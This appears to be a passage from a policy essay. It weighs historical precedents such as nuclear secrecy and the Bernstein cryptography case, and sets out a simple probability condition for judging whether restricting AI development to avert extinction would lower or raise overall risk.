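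Other people's reactions do little to settle what happened. Altman rejected a separate claim by Andreessen, that the administration wanted only a few large AI companies to exist, but did not address the remark about physics. He said, "I don't think it's true," and recalled no such proposal from his own meetings with officials, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. In March 2026 the White House adviser David Sacks called Andreessen's account "True," MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported, but Sacks worked for the next administration and gave no sign of having been at the meetings.

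The remark Horowitz attributes to the official fairly summarizes what Congress did in 1946, but that action is a weak precedent for classifying the mathematics behind AI because the Atomic Energy Act covers only nuclear subjects.

Horowitz's use of the history is no stronger. He wonders whether secrecy explains why fundamental physics has, in his view, made so little progress since Einstein and John von Neumann. But the Energy Department says the government had released all basic atomic science by 1953, and American law never stopped physicists abroad from working on it. He also argues that secrecy achieved nothing because the Soviet Union got the bomb's design anyway. Soviet spies did get around it, but it may still have delayed countries with fewer spies.

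His claim that regulating a model means outlawing math is also too broad. In the 1990s the government let Daniel Bernstein publish a mathematical paper but required a license for the matching code. A rule on finished AI models could make a similar distinction. The objection has much more force against a ban on publishing training methods, which could not make that distinction.

### When the stakes are extinction

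Some supporters of restrictions don't need a historical comparison, because they think the danger justifies almost any harm to research. Barnett and Scher think human extinction is likely if AI development continues on its present course. If they are right, an international halt that prevented extinction would be well worth the loss of tens of thousands of papers.

The reasoning holds only if the restriction works and does not stop necessary safety research. A restriction that fails could add to the danger by driving AI development into secret projects that outsiders can't check, or by keeping safety researchers from studying the systems that other people go on building.

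Suppose that a successful restriction lowers the chance of extinction by *a* percentage points and a failed one raises it by *b*. If the restriction succeeds with probability *w*, it lowers the overall risk only when

*wa* > (1 − *w*)*b*

or, rearranged, when *w* is greater than *b*/(*a* + *b*). With invented values of 5 points for *a* and 2 points for *b*, the restriction needs a better than 2/7, or 29%, chance of success. If failure would do as much harm as success would do good, it needs a better than even chance.

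This condition leaves out the number of lives at stake because that number would multiply both sides equally. Large stakes can outweigh lost papers and delayed medicines, but they can't justify a policy that is more likely to raise the risk of extinction than to lower it. The same applies to people who want to speed up. A government that believed losing to a rival would be catastrophic could cite the stakes to justify a race, but it would also have to show that racing lowers the total risk.

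Nobody has a reliable estimate of *w*. The nuclear and cryptography cases suggest that delay is a more realistic goal than permanent prevention. But none of them combined secrecy with worldwide monitoring of computer chips, so they are poor evidence about a treaty that would. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that a halt would be difficult to implement and isn't a complete strategy. They also rate its risk of locking in bad values or an authoritarian government as medium, though they rate the risk of losing control of AI as lower than in their other scenarios.

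One proposal is a more modest first step: build the ability to halt AI development without deciding yet whether to use it. People who doubt the risk of extinction might accept this, since the same monitoring could help against terrorism or other threats. It would burden researchers much less than an immediate ban. But officials would have to create inspectors, reporting rules and legal powers in advance, and the history of nuclear secrecy suggests that such institutions are hard to dismantle even if the danger turns out to be small.

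Supporters of restrictions could strengthen their case by explicitly protecting safety research. This would reduce the harm if a restriction failed and increase the benefit if it succeeded, so the policy would be worth trying at a lower chance of success. Reviewers would still have to decide which projects qualify, and a company that wanted to keep improving its models would have a strong incentive to call that work safety research.
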